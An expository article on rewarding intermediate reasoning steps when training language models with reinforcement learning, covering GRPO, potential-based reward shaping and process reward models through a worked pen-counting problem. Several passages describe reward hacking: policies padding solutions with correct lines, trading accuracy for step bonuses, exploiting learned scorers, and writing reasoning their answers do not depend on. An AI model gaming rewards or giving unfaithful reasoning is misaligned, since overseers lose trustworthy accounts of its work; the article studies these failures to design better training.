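# Rewarding correct intermediate steps in reinforcement learning

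## Final rewards, component rewards and intermediate structure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scored attempts. The system acts, a scoring rule returns a number (the reward), and a training algorithm makes actions that led to high scores more likely. Researchers trained game-playing programs and robot controllers this way long before they applied the method to language models. In a typical run today, a language model writes solutions to thousands of maths or coding problems, and a program checks each final answer.

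The designers of a training run choose what to reward. An outcome reward depends only on the final result. A component reward is added for one named part of the work, such as a sub-answer, a tool call, a plan, or a message from one module to the next. Component rewards can speed up learning and keep the work in a structure that a person can inspect. Inspection is harder to secure than faster learning, because a network can write a correct step without using it to reach its answer.

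### Policy, rollout and return

A policy is the learned rule that chooses the next action, here usually a neural network. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes how the standard formalism applies to a language model. The state is the prompt plus every token (a word or piece of a word) written so far. The action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token appended. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the last token. The return is the sum of the rewards along the rollout, and the goal of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

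Outcome rewards and step rewards differ in which tokens can receive a non-zero reward. With an outcome reward, every token except the last gets a reward of 0, so the return is one score R(x, y) for the whole response y to the prompt x. With step rewards, the final token of each step k receives a score R_k, and the return is R_1 + … + R_K. Pan and colleagues attribute the difficulty of learning from outcome rewards to this sparsity. Rollouts can also be long. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, gives lengths of about 500 tokens for school-level problems and 30,000 or more for hard competition maths. Agents that use tools can run for 100 turns or more.

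### Twelve boxes of pens

A small problem illustrates most of what follows. Someone has 12 boxes of 8 pens each, removes 15 pens and splits the rest equally among 3 people. If each pen costs 2, how much does one share cost?

The intended solution has three sub-answers: 12 × 8 = 96 pens, 96 − 15 = 81 pens left, and 81 ÷ 3 = 27 pens each. The final answer is 27 × 2 = 54. Suppose a policy makes four attempts.

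| Rollout | Pens at start | Pens left | Pens each | Final answer | Outcome reward | Sub-answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 81 | 27 | 54 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 96 | 81 | 27 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 96 | 111 | 37 | 74 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 84 | 69 | 23 | 46 | 0 | 0 |

Rollout B adds the price when it should multiply by it. Rollout C adds the 15 pens instead of subtracting them. Rollout D gets the first multiplication wrong, then carries out the remaining steps correctly on the wrong number. The outcome reward is 0 for all three, so it doesn't distinguish an error in the last step from one in the first. A component reward of 1 for each correct sub-answer does, but it gives D no credit for its later steps, even though their arithmetic is valid. A different score could reward valid steps instead of expected values. Process reward models, which are trained to score individual reasoning steps,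 are one attempt at this.

The three columns of sub-answers are an intermediate structure, which divides the work into parts with assigned meanings. Other structures can also be correct. A solver could price all 81 pens at 162 and split that sum three ways, which also gives 54. A component reward tied to the number 27 gives no credit for that third step. The designer may want this restriction if a person or another module will look for "pens each" in that place, but otherwise it is unnecessary.

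### Credit assignment and GRPO

Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later result. The advantage of an action expresses this credit as Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the return the policy can expect from state s, and Q(s, a) is the return it can expect after taking action a in that state.

Suppose the policy reaches 54 in a quarter of its attempts at the pen problem, and in half of the attempts that begin with a correct 96. Writing 96 then has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25. If the policy never reaches 54 after writing 111 in the next line, writing 111 has an advantage of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Rollout C contains both the good action and the bad one.

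Estimating these values token by token takes many extra rollouts or a separate network that predicts them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, avoids the cost. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and scores each against the others:

advantage of rollout i = (reward of i − group mean) / group standard deviation

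The outcome rewards in the pen example are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Rollout A gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 ≈ +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it, so it penalizes the correct 96 in rollout C as much as the mistaken 111. Zhang calls this a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter rollouts. The problem is worse with agents, where one wrong tool call at turn 3 and the dozens of correct actions after it all get the same penalty.

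*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to prompts on which the rewards vary little. One success in a group of four gets an advantage of +1.73, while two successes in four get +1.00 each.

With component rewards, a response earns one point for each right sub-answer and one for a right final answer. The totals are 4, 3, 1 and 0, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.58, so the advantages become +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The three failures are now ranked, but B has a positive advantage, so training makes all of its tokens more likely, including the wrong 29. A GRPO variant for scored steps handles B better. It normalises the step scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. In the pen example, the first line of B then gets +2 and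 its last line −1.

### Why designers add component rewards

The most practical reason is that hard problems produce few successes. If all four rollouts had missed 54, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) gives the probability of such a dead group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, for a success rate p and a group of G rollouts with rewards of 0 or 1. With a 5% success rate and eight rollouts, this is about 66%. Easy problems also produce dead groups, but the policy has little left to learn from them.

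Their counts suggest that the hard case is common. For a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 45.6% of prompts from MATH, a set of competition problems, earned no reward. One pass of GRPO training reduced the share only to 39.9%. On the harder DAPO-MATH set, the share fell from 82.9% to 78.2%, and a model with 7 billion parameters did only slightly better. For these groups, only the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model still affects training, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that this can lead to drift or even unlearning. Step scores restore a signal here because B, C and D still differ when A is missing.

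Designers also want the steps to be right, but an outcome reward gives full credit to a correct answer reached through bad steps. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, call a rollout a flawed positive if its final answer is correct but at least one step is logically invalid. They had another language model judge the correct rollouts of three models and found that 20% to 40% were flawed. When they trained one model on outcomes alone, its accuracy rose steadily while the flawed share stayed near 30%. Treating flawed positives as failures slowed early gains but gave better final results on a competition test. This fits their interpretation that unsound shortcuts help a weak model but hold back a stronger one. The percentages depend on the judging model's accuracy, and Ding and colleagues found that many such judges flag trivial faults like unsimplified fractions.

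Human annotators have also found, on a smaller scale, that flawed reasoning can reach correct answers. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted such solutions from a small model into six types. In one example, the solver gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the final answer is still correct because the question asks for |x|. In another, the solver cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4, which is correct. They use "miracle steps" to mean jumps to the correct expression without a derivation.

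Component rewards reduce this problem only as much as their checks allow. A check that compares the third sub-answer with 27 would also pass a line that reads "81 − 54 = 27", so the flaw that affected the final answer now affects the sub-answer.

The remaining reason for requiring intermediate structure is that it leaves a record people can check. If the policy has to put the number of pens left in a fixed place, a person can read 111 there and locate the mistake in rollout C at once. *VeriLogic* (2026) takes this further for logic problems, giving separate rewards for the final answer, a valid format and each line of argument. Within each line of argument, it scores the verdict against the known label, checks the submitted proof, and tests whether reasoning, proof and decision agree. A correct final answer does not determine those local rewards. However, the checks cover explicit verdicts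 and proofs, so a sentence of ordinary reasoning between them can still be wrong.

Adding rewards for intermediate steps can change which policy is best. The well-known exception is a reward based on a potential function, which assigns a number to each state and rewards the agent according to how that number changes.

### Correct steps, used steps and matching computation

Suppose training has worked, and the model now writes 96, 81, 27 and 54 every time. We could make three claims about it. The weakest is that the steps are correct, which anyone can check by hand. A stronger claim is that the answer depends on the steps, so that changing the written 27 to 28 would change the 54. The strongest is that the internal computation matches the steps, meaning that the network represents the pens at the start, pens left and pens each, and combines these quantities using the operations stated in the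 text. Component rewards of the kind in the table directly reward only the correctness of the steps.

Intermediate steps can be correct even when the final answer doesn't depend on them. The pen problem may have appeared in the training data, so that the network has 54 available before it writes anything. It would then write 96, 81 and 27, all correct, but would still answer 54 if someone changed the 27 to 28. Mang and colleagues have evidence that such early access to the answer is common. They made their model answer without any working and kept its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct one for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test set, and for 83% of problems with miracle steps. The researchers suspect memorisation, but allowing 64 candidates makes the test easy to pass, and the result is stronger evidence that a shortcut exists than that the model uses it.

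In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short and checking whether the answer changed. On 19 of 40 tasks, outcome-only training of a model with 3 billion parameters lowered this dependence. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. The models were small and could solve many of the puzzle-like tasks without written reasoning, so the proportion may not hold for larger systems or harder problems.

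A reader who has only the text can easily miss the difference. Anyone can work out 54 from 96, 81, 27 and the price, so the text is sufficient to support the answer. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), a study of models that rate image quality, distinguishes this sufficiency from necessity, which would require the answer to depend on the text. An answer can also depend on text that is wrong. In rollout C the 74 may follow entirely from the mistaken 111, in which case the text accurately shows the error behind the answer.

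A network's answer can also depend on its written sub-answers when its internal computation doesn't match the written steps. For example, a network trained on problems where the price was nearly always 2 might learn to finish by adding the last written number to itself. If that number is 27, it writes "27 × 2 = 54". Changing the 27 to 28 changes the answer to 56, the same result as multiplying by the price, so a test that edits the sub-answers finds nothing wrong. But the network doesn't multiply by the price internally, so if pens cost 3 each, it would still answer 54 instead of 81.

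The reverse is also possible. A network could compute 96, 81, 27 and 54 in its layers before it writes anything, using the same operations it later writes out. Its computation would match the text, but editing the text would not change the answer.

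## Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Designers usually add rewards for intermediate steps to guide training, a practice called reward shaping. They hope that training will find the best policy sooner, and that the policy with the highest total reward will still be the one that does the task best. However, these rewards can interfere with learning the task. Shaping goes wrong when the rewards for the steps add up to more than the reward for finishing.

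The standard example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then drive it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent gained reward whenever it headed closer to the goal, and turning back carried no penalty. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost none on the part that led away.

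Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a row of four positions and a goal after the last one. Each move along the row has a reward of −1, and the move into the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so going forward and back gains 1 each time. An agent that does this forever collects more than the 106 it would get by going straight to the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move away, the round trip totals −2, the same as without the added rewards. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state the general condition that, for tasks without discounting, the added rewards must sum to zero around every cycle of states.

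### The theorem and its proof

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of added reward that always meets this condition. It pays out changes in a potential function Φ. When action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, there is no discounting, and the added reward equals the change in potential. According to the theorem, a policy is optimal with this added reward if and only if it is optimal without it.

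The proof is short if one adds up the shaping rewards along a rollout, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, does. For three steps, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain. For a rollout of N steps with an original return of U, this gives

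shaped return = U + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The policy cannot change Φ(s₀), because the agent has not yet acted in the starting state s₀, so Φ(s₀) shifts all returns from that state by the same amount. The other term, γᴺΦ(s_N), approaches zero as N grows in a task that never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, this term needs separate treatment.

Klassen also gives a stronger result, that shaping lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by exactly Φ(s) for every policy, not just the best one. Policies that were close to optimal therefore stay equally close, and the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), does not change.

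*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that potential shaping is the only additive reward guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged when the designer knows little about the task. This is true even if the guarantee only has to cover a fairly small set of rules for how actions change the state. A designer who knows the task has more options, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of reward changes that preserve a given task's best policies. For example, if a task rewards only right answers, raising that reward from 1 to 1.1 doesn't change the best policy, although the extra 0.1 doesn't come from a potential.

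### Why the potential must end at zero

Grześ shows that shaping can change the best policy, using a task with two possible endings. One ending gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards for entering them are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. The error comes entirely from the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on the final state the agent's actions lead to.

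He solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever a rollout stops. He had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final move, but that only shifts the problem back by one step, since the states just before the two endings can also have unequal potentials. With a final potential of zero, the shaping reward on the last move cancels whatever potential the agent has built up, whether positive or negative.

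The rule also applies to rollouts stopped by a time limit. The state where time runs out counts as an ending for that rollout, although it can keep its usual potential in rollouts that continue past it. For example, a language model may reach its token limit halfway through a solution. If the training code then fails to subtract the potential at the end, the policy can gain reward by building up potential and never giving an answer.

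### Eight correct steps and a wrong answer

The pen problem shows how much it matters to subtract the bonuses later. Suppose a correct final answer earns 1 and each correct line of working before it earns a bonus of 0.25. Rollout A writes 96, 81 and 27, then answers 54, and earns 1.75 in total.

Another rollout breaks the same calculation into eight correct lines: 10 × 8 = 80, 2 × 8 = 16, 80 + 16 = 96, 96 − 10 = 86, 86 − 5 = 81, 60 ÷ 3 = 20, 21 ÷ 3 = 7 and 20 + 7 = 27. It then makes the same mistake as rollout B and answers 29, but it earns 2.0, more than rollout A, which solved the problem. With a smaller bonus, a wrong answer can still beat rollout A if it has more correct lines. At 0.1 per line, it needs 14.

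To give the same bonus through a potential, let Φ be 0.25 times the number of correct lines so far, and zero once the policy has given its final answer. Rewards are not discounted here.

| Rollout | Correct lines | Total with plain bonus | Shaping reward on the final answer | Total with potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, answers 54 | 3 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1 |
| Long, answers 29 | 8 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 0 |

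The policy still receives 0.25 when it writes each correct line. The final step then subtracts the sum of these rewards, so each total again equals the outcome reward.

### Keeping a structure means changing the objective

The same cancellation removes any lasting reason to write the sub-answers. A policy that writes 96, 81, 27 and 54 earns 1, the same as a policy that writes only 54. Shaping may lead training to the structured route first, but once both routes succeed equally often, the reward doesn't favour either. Discounting favours the shorter answer. With γ = 0.99, an immediate 54 is worth 1 and a 54 on the fourth line is worth about 0.97. Potential-based shaping can't reverse this preference, because it preserves the original ranking of policies.

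A designer who wants to keep the sub-answers therefore has to change which policies are best. A plain bonus of 0.25 for each of the three named sub-answers does this, because the structured solution then earns 1.75 and the bare answer earns 1. Since only three sub-answers can earn the bonus, padding the solution doesn't raise the reward, and no single wrong answer can outscore a right one.

But under the new preference, an equally correct solution that prices the pens before splitting them earns only 1.5, so it is no longer among the best. More seriously, a policy can earn more reward by being less accurate. If the structured route always gets the sub-answers right but reaches 54 only 60% of the time, its expected reward is 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.35, which is more than a policy earns by answering 54 directly every time. The size of the bonus determines how much accuracy the designer is willing to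 trade for the structure, and practical rules for combining rewards often try to limit that trade.

### The shaping total cancels in GRPO

Policy-preserving rewards have a further limitation for language models trained with GRPO. Without discounting, and with a final potential of zero, the shaping rewards in a rollout add up to −Φ(s₀). The starting state s₀ is the prompt, so this sum is the same for every answer to that prompt, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean reward from each answer's reward.

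If the pen prompt has a potential of 0.4, the totals for rollouts A to D change from 1, 0, 0 and 0 to 0.6, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.4. The mean falls by 0.4 and the standard deviation stays the same, so the advantages are still +1.73 for A and −0.58 for the others. If all four rollouts fail, their totals are equal and the group remains dead. As long as the algorithm uses only each rollout's total, potential-based shaping therefore can't provide a learning signal in the dead groups that Agrawal and colleagues counted. The plain component rewards in the earlier example could rank the three failures because they changed the objective.

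Shaping can still affect training if the algorithm assigns credit to single steps, as the GRPO variant for scored steps does. The table shows the sum of the rewards from each line onward, before any normalisation, when each correct sub-answer adds 0.25 to the potential.

| Rollout | First line | Second line | Third line | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (96, 81, 27, 54) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
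| B (96, 81, 27, 29) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| C (96, 111, 37, 74) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| D (84, 69, 23, 46) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column is just the outcome reward. In the last column, the mistaken 29 in rollout B gets the lowest value because it spoiled the most promising position. But B's correct 81 and C's mistaken 111 both get −0.25, because each follows one right sub-answer in a rollout that ends in a wrong answer.

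Each entry is the outcome minus the potential before that line, so the potential works as a forecast. Subtracting a forecast doesn't change the average direction of training, as expected since the true advantages don't change either, but it reduces the noise if the forecast is good. Crediting each line only with its own shaping reward, +0.25 and 0, would separate 81 from 111. But then the repayment would affect only the final answer, and the earlier lines would again get a plain bonus that rewards padding.

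Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the best return available from each state. After shaping with it, every state has an optimal value of zero, and a mistake immediately gets a negative expected reward. Nobody has this function before solving the task, but this ideal explains why some step scores use the change in the estimated probability of success.

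### Learning speed with subgoals

Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged can only help by speeding up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell built one of their test potentials from subgoals. Their agent had to pick up four numbered flags on a grid in order and then reach a goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal directly and n is the number of flags collected. Each new flag therefore raised the potential by t/5, much as each sub-answer does in the pen example.

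Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) converted intrinsic motivation rewards into potential form in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. These are extra rewards for behaviour such as exploring, and they can distract an agent from its task. In two small grid environments, the conversion stopped the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could also speed up training.

Plain rewards for subgoals can speed up learning too. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2022) measures the speedup in sweeps of value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly recalculates the value of every state from the states that follow it. Each sweep carries information about a reward back one step. In the paper's small maze, the goal is eight steps from the start, so an agent with only a final reward needs eight sweeps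 to find its way. Two subgoals divide the route into stretches of at most three steps, so an agent also rewarded at each subgoal needs only three sweeps.

They also trained agents on a small version of Pacman, where the player wins by eating all the food before a ghost catches it. The agent received a reward of 10 for winning and -10 for losing. The researchers varied the rewards for eating a food pellet and for surviving a move.

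| Reward per pellet | Reward per move survived | Wins after 1,000 training episodes | Wins after 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% | 12.9% |

Rewarding food made a very large difference early in training and almost none at the end. Rewarding survival did lasting harm because the agent concentrated on dodging the ghost. The agent can eat each pellet only once, but it can collect the survival reward on every move, much like the repeatable reward in the bicycle example.

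Zhai and colleagues assume in their theory that the agent can visit each subgoal at most once per episode. Under this condition, the agent still finds the shortest path if every route passes through the same subgoals in the same order. But if different routes pass through different subgoals, it learns to reach the goal with less computation and may settle on a longer route. They found the same trade-off in grid-world experiments with several standard learning algorithms.

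The speed result applies only loosely to language models. The theory assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes, and it counts sweeps over a table of states rather than sampled rollouts. A reasoning step also isn't naturally a one-time subgoal. A model can write the same intermediate result, such as 96, twice, so the scoring program has to reward only the first occurrence.

### How many examples step labels save

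Other theoretical work studies how much data a learner needs if it can observe the steps. Observing them helps most clearly in supervised learning, where the learner copies complete correct solutions. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) explains this benefit by treating a solution of T tokens as T separate examples of the rule for choosing the next token. Earlier work had proved that the number of solutions required grows at most with the logarithm of their length. That paper and *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) both prove that it doesn't have to grow with length at all. But a complete correct solution contains far more information than a reward, since a score of 0 for writing 111, for example, doesn't reveal that the right number was 81.

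Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), addresses step labels more directly. It considers learning a verifier, a program that judges whether a chain of n reasoning steps reaches the right answer. Guo claims that a learner with only final-answer labels needs more examples than one with a correctness label for every step, by a factor that grows in proportion to n/log n. For 20 steps, n/ln n is about 6.7, and for 100 steps it is about 21.7. On MATH, where chains averaged 14.3 steps, the formula gives 5.4 and Guo reports a measured factor of 4.8.

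The claim depends on a condition called chain non-redundancy, which requires at least two ways of generating solutions that give the same distribution of final answers but differ in their intermediate steps. Most practical models probably meet this condition. Intuitively, a faulty step can be anywhere in the chain, and the final answer gives little information about where.

The proof is less convincing than the intuition. Guo's theorem gives an upper limit on the error with step labels and a lower limit on the error without them, and both are proportional to n. Dividing one by the other cancels n and leaves roughly ln T / ln(T/n) for T examples, which is close to 1 when T is large, so the stated limits don't produce the n/log n factor by themselves. Guo extends the result from verifiers to reinforcement learning by asserting that rewards for each step work like correctness labels, without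 analysing how a policy explores. The measured factor is some evidence that step labels save data when training a verifier, but the growth rate and its extension to policies need better support.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach a conclusion that seems to point the other way. They prove that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors that are polynomial in the number of steps H. Their learner has a fixed set of rollouts, each with only its total reward. It fits a model that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the recorded totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards and runs any algorithm that needs them. For any policy, the error in its estimated return is at most proportional to

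H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / |D|)

where |D| is the number of rollouts, |R| the number of candidate reward models, δ the accepted probability of failure, and C a measure of coverage. C compares how often the policy takes an action in a state with how often the data contain that action in that state, and uses the largest ratio. The theorem also assumes that the true reward model is among the candidates.

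Coverage of single actions is enough. In a task with 20 choices between two options, where the state doesn't record earlier choices, C is 2 if the data contain random choices and the policy always picks the same option. The corresponding ratio for whole rollouts is 2²⁰, or about a million. Many researchers had assumed that learning from outcomes would depend on this larger ratio.

Language models don't get this benefit in the usual formalism, where the state is all the text so far. The last state and token then identify the whole rollout, so the two ratios are equal. The standard guarantees for learning from step rewards use the same C, so neither kind of supervision has a useful guarantee unless the data already contain rollouts much like those of the target policy.

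Guo argues that the two results are compatible, which is mathematically correct because Jia and colleagues ignore polynomial factors in n, and a saving of n/log n is smaller than such a factor. These factors can be large in practice. Under the bound from Jia and colleagues, doubling the number of steps can multiply the required number of rollouts by eight. They think any observed gap between outcome and step supervision probably comes from the algorithms rather than from a basic lack of information.

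"Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?" proves that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal step reward, and that using Q-functions instead can lead to worse policies. On average, an advantage equals the original reward plus V(s′) − V(s), where V is the policy's expected future reward from a state. This difference is a shaping reward with V as the potential, so the shaping theorem implies that adding it leaves the best policy unchanged. A Q-function doesn't subtract V(s), so its rewards can keep accumulating while the rollout stays in promising states.

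Step rewards recovered from outcomes may not show which steps are correct. In the pen problem, one reward model could assign 1 to a right final answer and 0 to everything else. Another could also assign 0.25 to each right sub-answer and subtract the sum of these step rewards at the end. Both fit every recorded total exactly and rank policies in the same order, so no amount of outcome data can distinguish them. If a step's score is supposed to show that the step is correct, the designer needs another source of information.

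## How an intermediate step gets its score

A designer can score an intermediate step by comparing it with a known sub-answer, running a formal checker or a program on it, or asking people to label it. Other methods complete the solution many times from that step, ask a language model to grade the step against a rubric, or measure how much the step changes the chance of success. Some of these scores estimate whether a step is correct and others estimate whether it helps, and policies can exploit the difference.

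### Known sub-answers and mechanical checks

If the training data include worked solutions, the easiest way to score a step is to have a program compare it with the known sub-answers. The program returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. As the pen problem showed, this check can reject a valid alternative and accept a correct number reached through nonsensical reasoning.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used this kind of score to compare step rewards with outcome rewards in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with worked solutions. For one version, the reward was the share of its steps that matched the reference calculations, with a penalty for writing more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. For another, the reward was 1 for a right final answer. Accuracy on the 1,319 test problems was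 63.7% with step rewards and 53.8% with outcome rewards. The last reference calculation usually produces the final answer, so the step reward probably included some reward for getting that answer right.

The written solutions did not improve along with the accuracy. In a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the step-rewarded model's traces were valid, compared with 40% of the outcome-rewarded model's. Their lengths differed from the reference by 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6. The share of matching steps, which the training had rewarded, was also lower (64% against 77%). These figures contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that step rewards made steps more valid and brought lengths closer to the reference. The sample is small, with about 10 valid traces against 18, but it does not support the claim that step rewards improved the reasoning.

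A formal checker requires each step to be written in a language with exact rules, such as Lean, so that a computer can verify every line of a proof. Given a statement and a proof, it either accepts the proof or reports where it fails. Mistakes usually come from the translation into the formal language. If a policy translates "removes 15 pens" as 96 + 15 instead of 96 - 15, it can prove that the result is 111, and the checker will correctly accept the proof.

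Program execution has a similar weakness. It takes an expression or a piece of code and returns a value or a list of passed tests. A calculator catches the 84 in rollout D, where 12 × 8 should give 96, but it confirms that 96 + 15 = 111 in rollout C. For longer programs, the tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include.

### Human labels and the first process reward models

The first process reward models relied on human labels. In 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer alone in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*. People labelled the steps of model-written solutions to GSM8K problems. Training on final answers alone gave similar final accuracy with less labelling, but correct reasoning required step labels or a reward model that imitated them. Compared with the previous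 best results, their systems reduced final-answer errors from 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with correct answers, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), about 800,000 across 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation on a wrong number counts as correct. In rollout C, for example, they would accept 96, reject 111 and leave the later steps unlabeled.

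A process reward model is trained on these labels as an ordinary classifier. It takes as input the problem and the solution up to the end of a step, and outputs a probability p that the step is correct. Training reduces −log p if the label is positive and −log(1 − p) if it is negative. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of all steps to score a whole solution, then used the scores to choose one of 1,860 attempts at each of 500 test problems. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% using a model that scored only outcomes and 69.6% taking the most common answer.

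This experiment used the step scores to choose among finished solutions, not to train a policy. Training is harder because the policy changes in response to the scores. Pan and colleagues point out that the policy then produces text increasingly unlike the scorer's training data, so the scorer has to extrapolate.

### Labels from repeated completion

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) labeled steps without human annotators. A language model completes the solution several times from a given step. The step's label is either the share of completions that reach the right answer, or 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. If four of eight completions from a correct step reach the right answer, the step gets 0.5 under the first method and 1 under the second.

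These labels can be wrong in both directions. If one of eight completions after the mistaken 111 corrects the error and reaches the right answer, the simpler label is 1, so training treats 111 as a correct step. A correct step on a hard problem gets 0 if every completion fails. The method also needs a lot of computation, since eight completions for each step of a 14-step solution add up to 112 extra attempts.

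DeepSeek decided not to use a process reward model for R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, and the R1 report gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned scorer is prone to reward hacking, and retraining it takes resources and complicates the training process. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding searches, but thought the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

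In work from 2026, some scorers learn to find faulty steps from final-answer labels alone. This has weakened the objection about labels, but reward hacking remains a problem.

### Correct steps and helpful steps

Repeated completion measures the chance of success after a step, but labels based on it are often used to judge whether the step is correct. The pen problem shows why the two differ. Suppose a policy has written 96 and reaches 54 from there half the time. The table lists five possible next lines with made-up chances of success.

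| Next line | Correct? | Chance of reaching 54 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 − 15 = 81 | yes | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| 96 is an even number | yes | 0.50 | 0 |
| Let p be the pens each, so 3p + 15 = 96 | yes | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 96 + 15 = 111 | no | 0 | −0.50 |
| So the answer is 54 | right, but unsupported | 1.00 | +0.50 |

The line about even numbers is true but doesn't help, so it gets full marks for correctness and zero for progress, which is the change in the policy's chance of success. The equation is also correct and would help a policy that was good at algebra, but this policy isn't, so the equation lowers its chance of success. The unsupported answer gets the highest progress score, although it skips reasoning that a designer may want to see.

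The change in the last column is the advantage from the first section, so it depends on whose chance of success the designer measures. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) measure that of a second policy, called a prover. If the prover can solve the problem from any point, or can never solve it, the change is near zero for every step. The prover therefore has to be good enough to benefit from a useful step but weak enough to need one. Training with their step rewards took a fifth to a sixth as many samples as training on outcome scores, and raised accuracy by more than 6% in comparison.

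Completing a solution many times is not the only way to estimate progress. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use the policy's own probability of the known answer. After each step k, they calculate ℓₖ, the average log-probability per token that the policy would assign to the reference answer at that point. The step's reward is

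gₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − highest earlier ℓ)

A step earns a reward only if it makes the right answer more likely than at any earlier point. Suppose the probability of the right answer, 54, is 0.10 at the start and 0.20 after the correct 96, falls to 0.05 after the mistaken 111, and reaches 0.40 once the policy corrects itself to 81. If 54 is a single token, the rewards are ln 2 ≈ 0.69, then 0, then 0.69 again. If the method rewarded every increase, the correction would earn ln 8 ≈ 2.08, and the policy could gain extra reward by making mistakes and fixing them.

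The rewards add up to the highest ℓ in the rollout minus its starting value. Useless lines add nothing, nor do repeated lines that don't raise the probability. But the sum isn't subtracted at the end, so the method lacks the guarantee of the shaping theorem in the previous section. Wang and colleagues don't claim that it preserves the best policy. An unsupported "So the answer is 54" would also earn a large reward if it raised the probability of 54.

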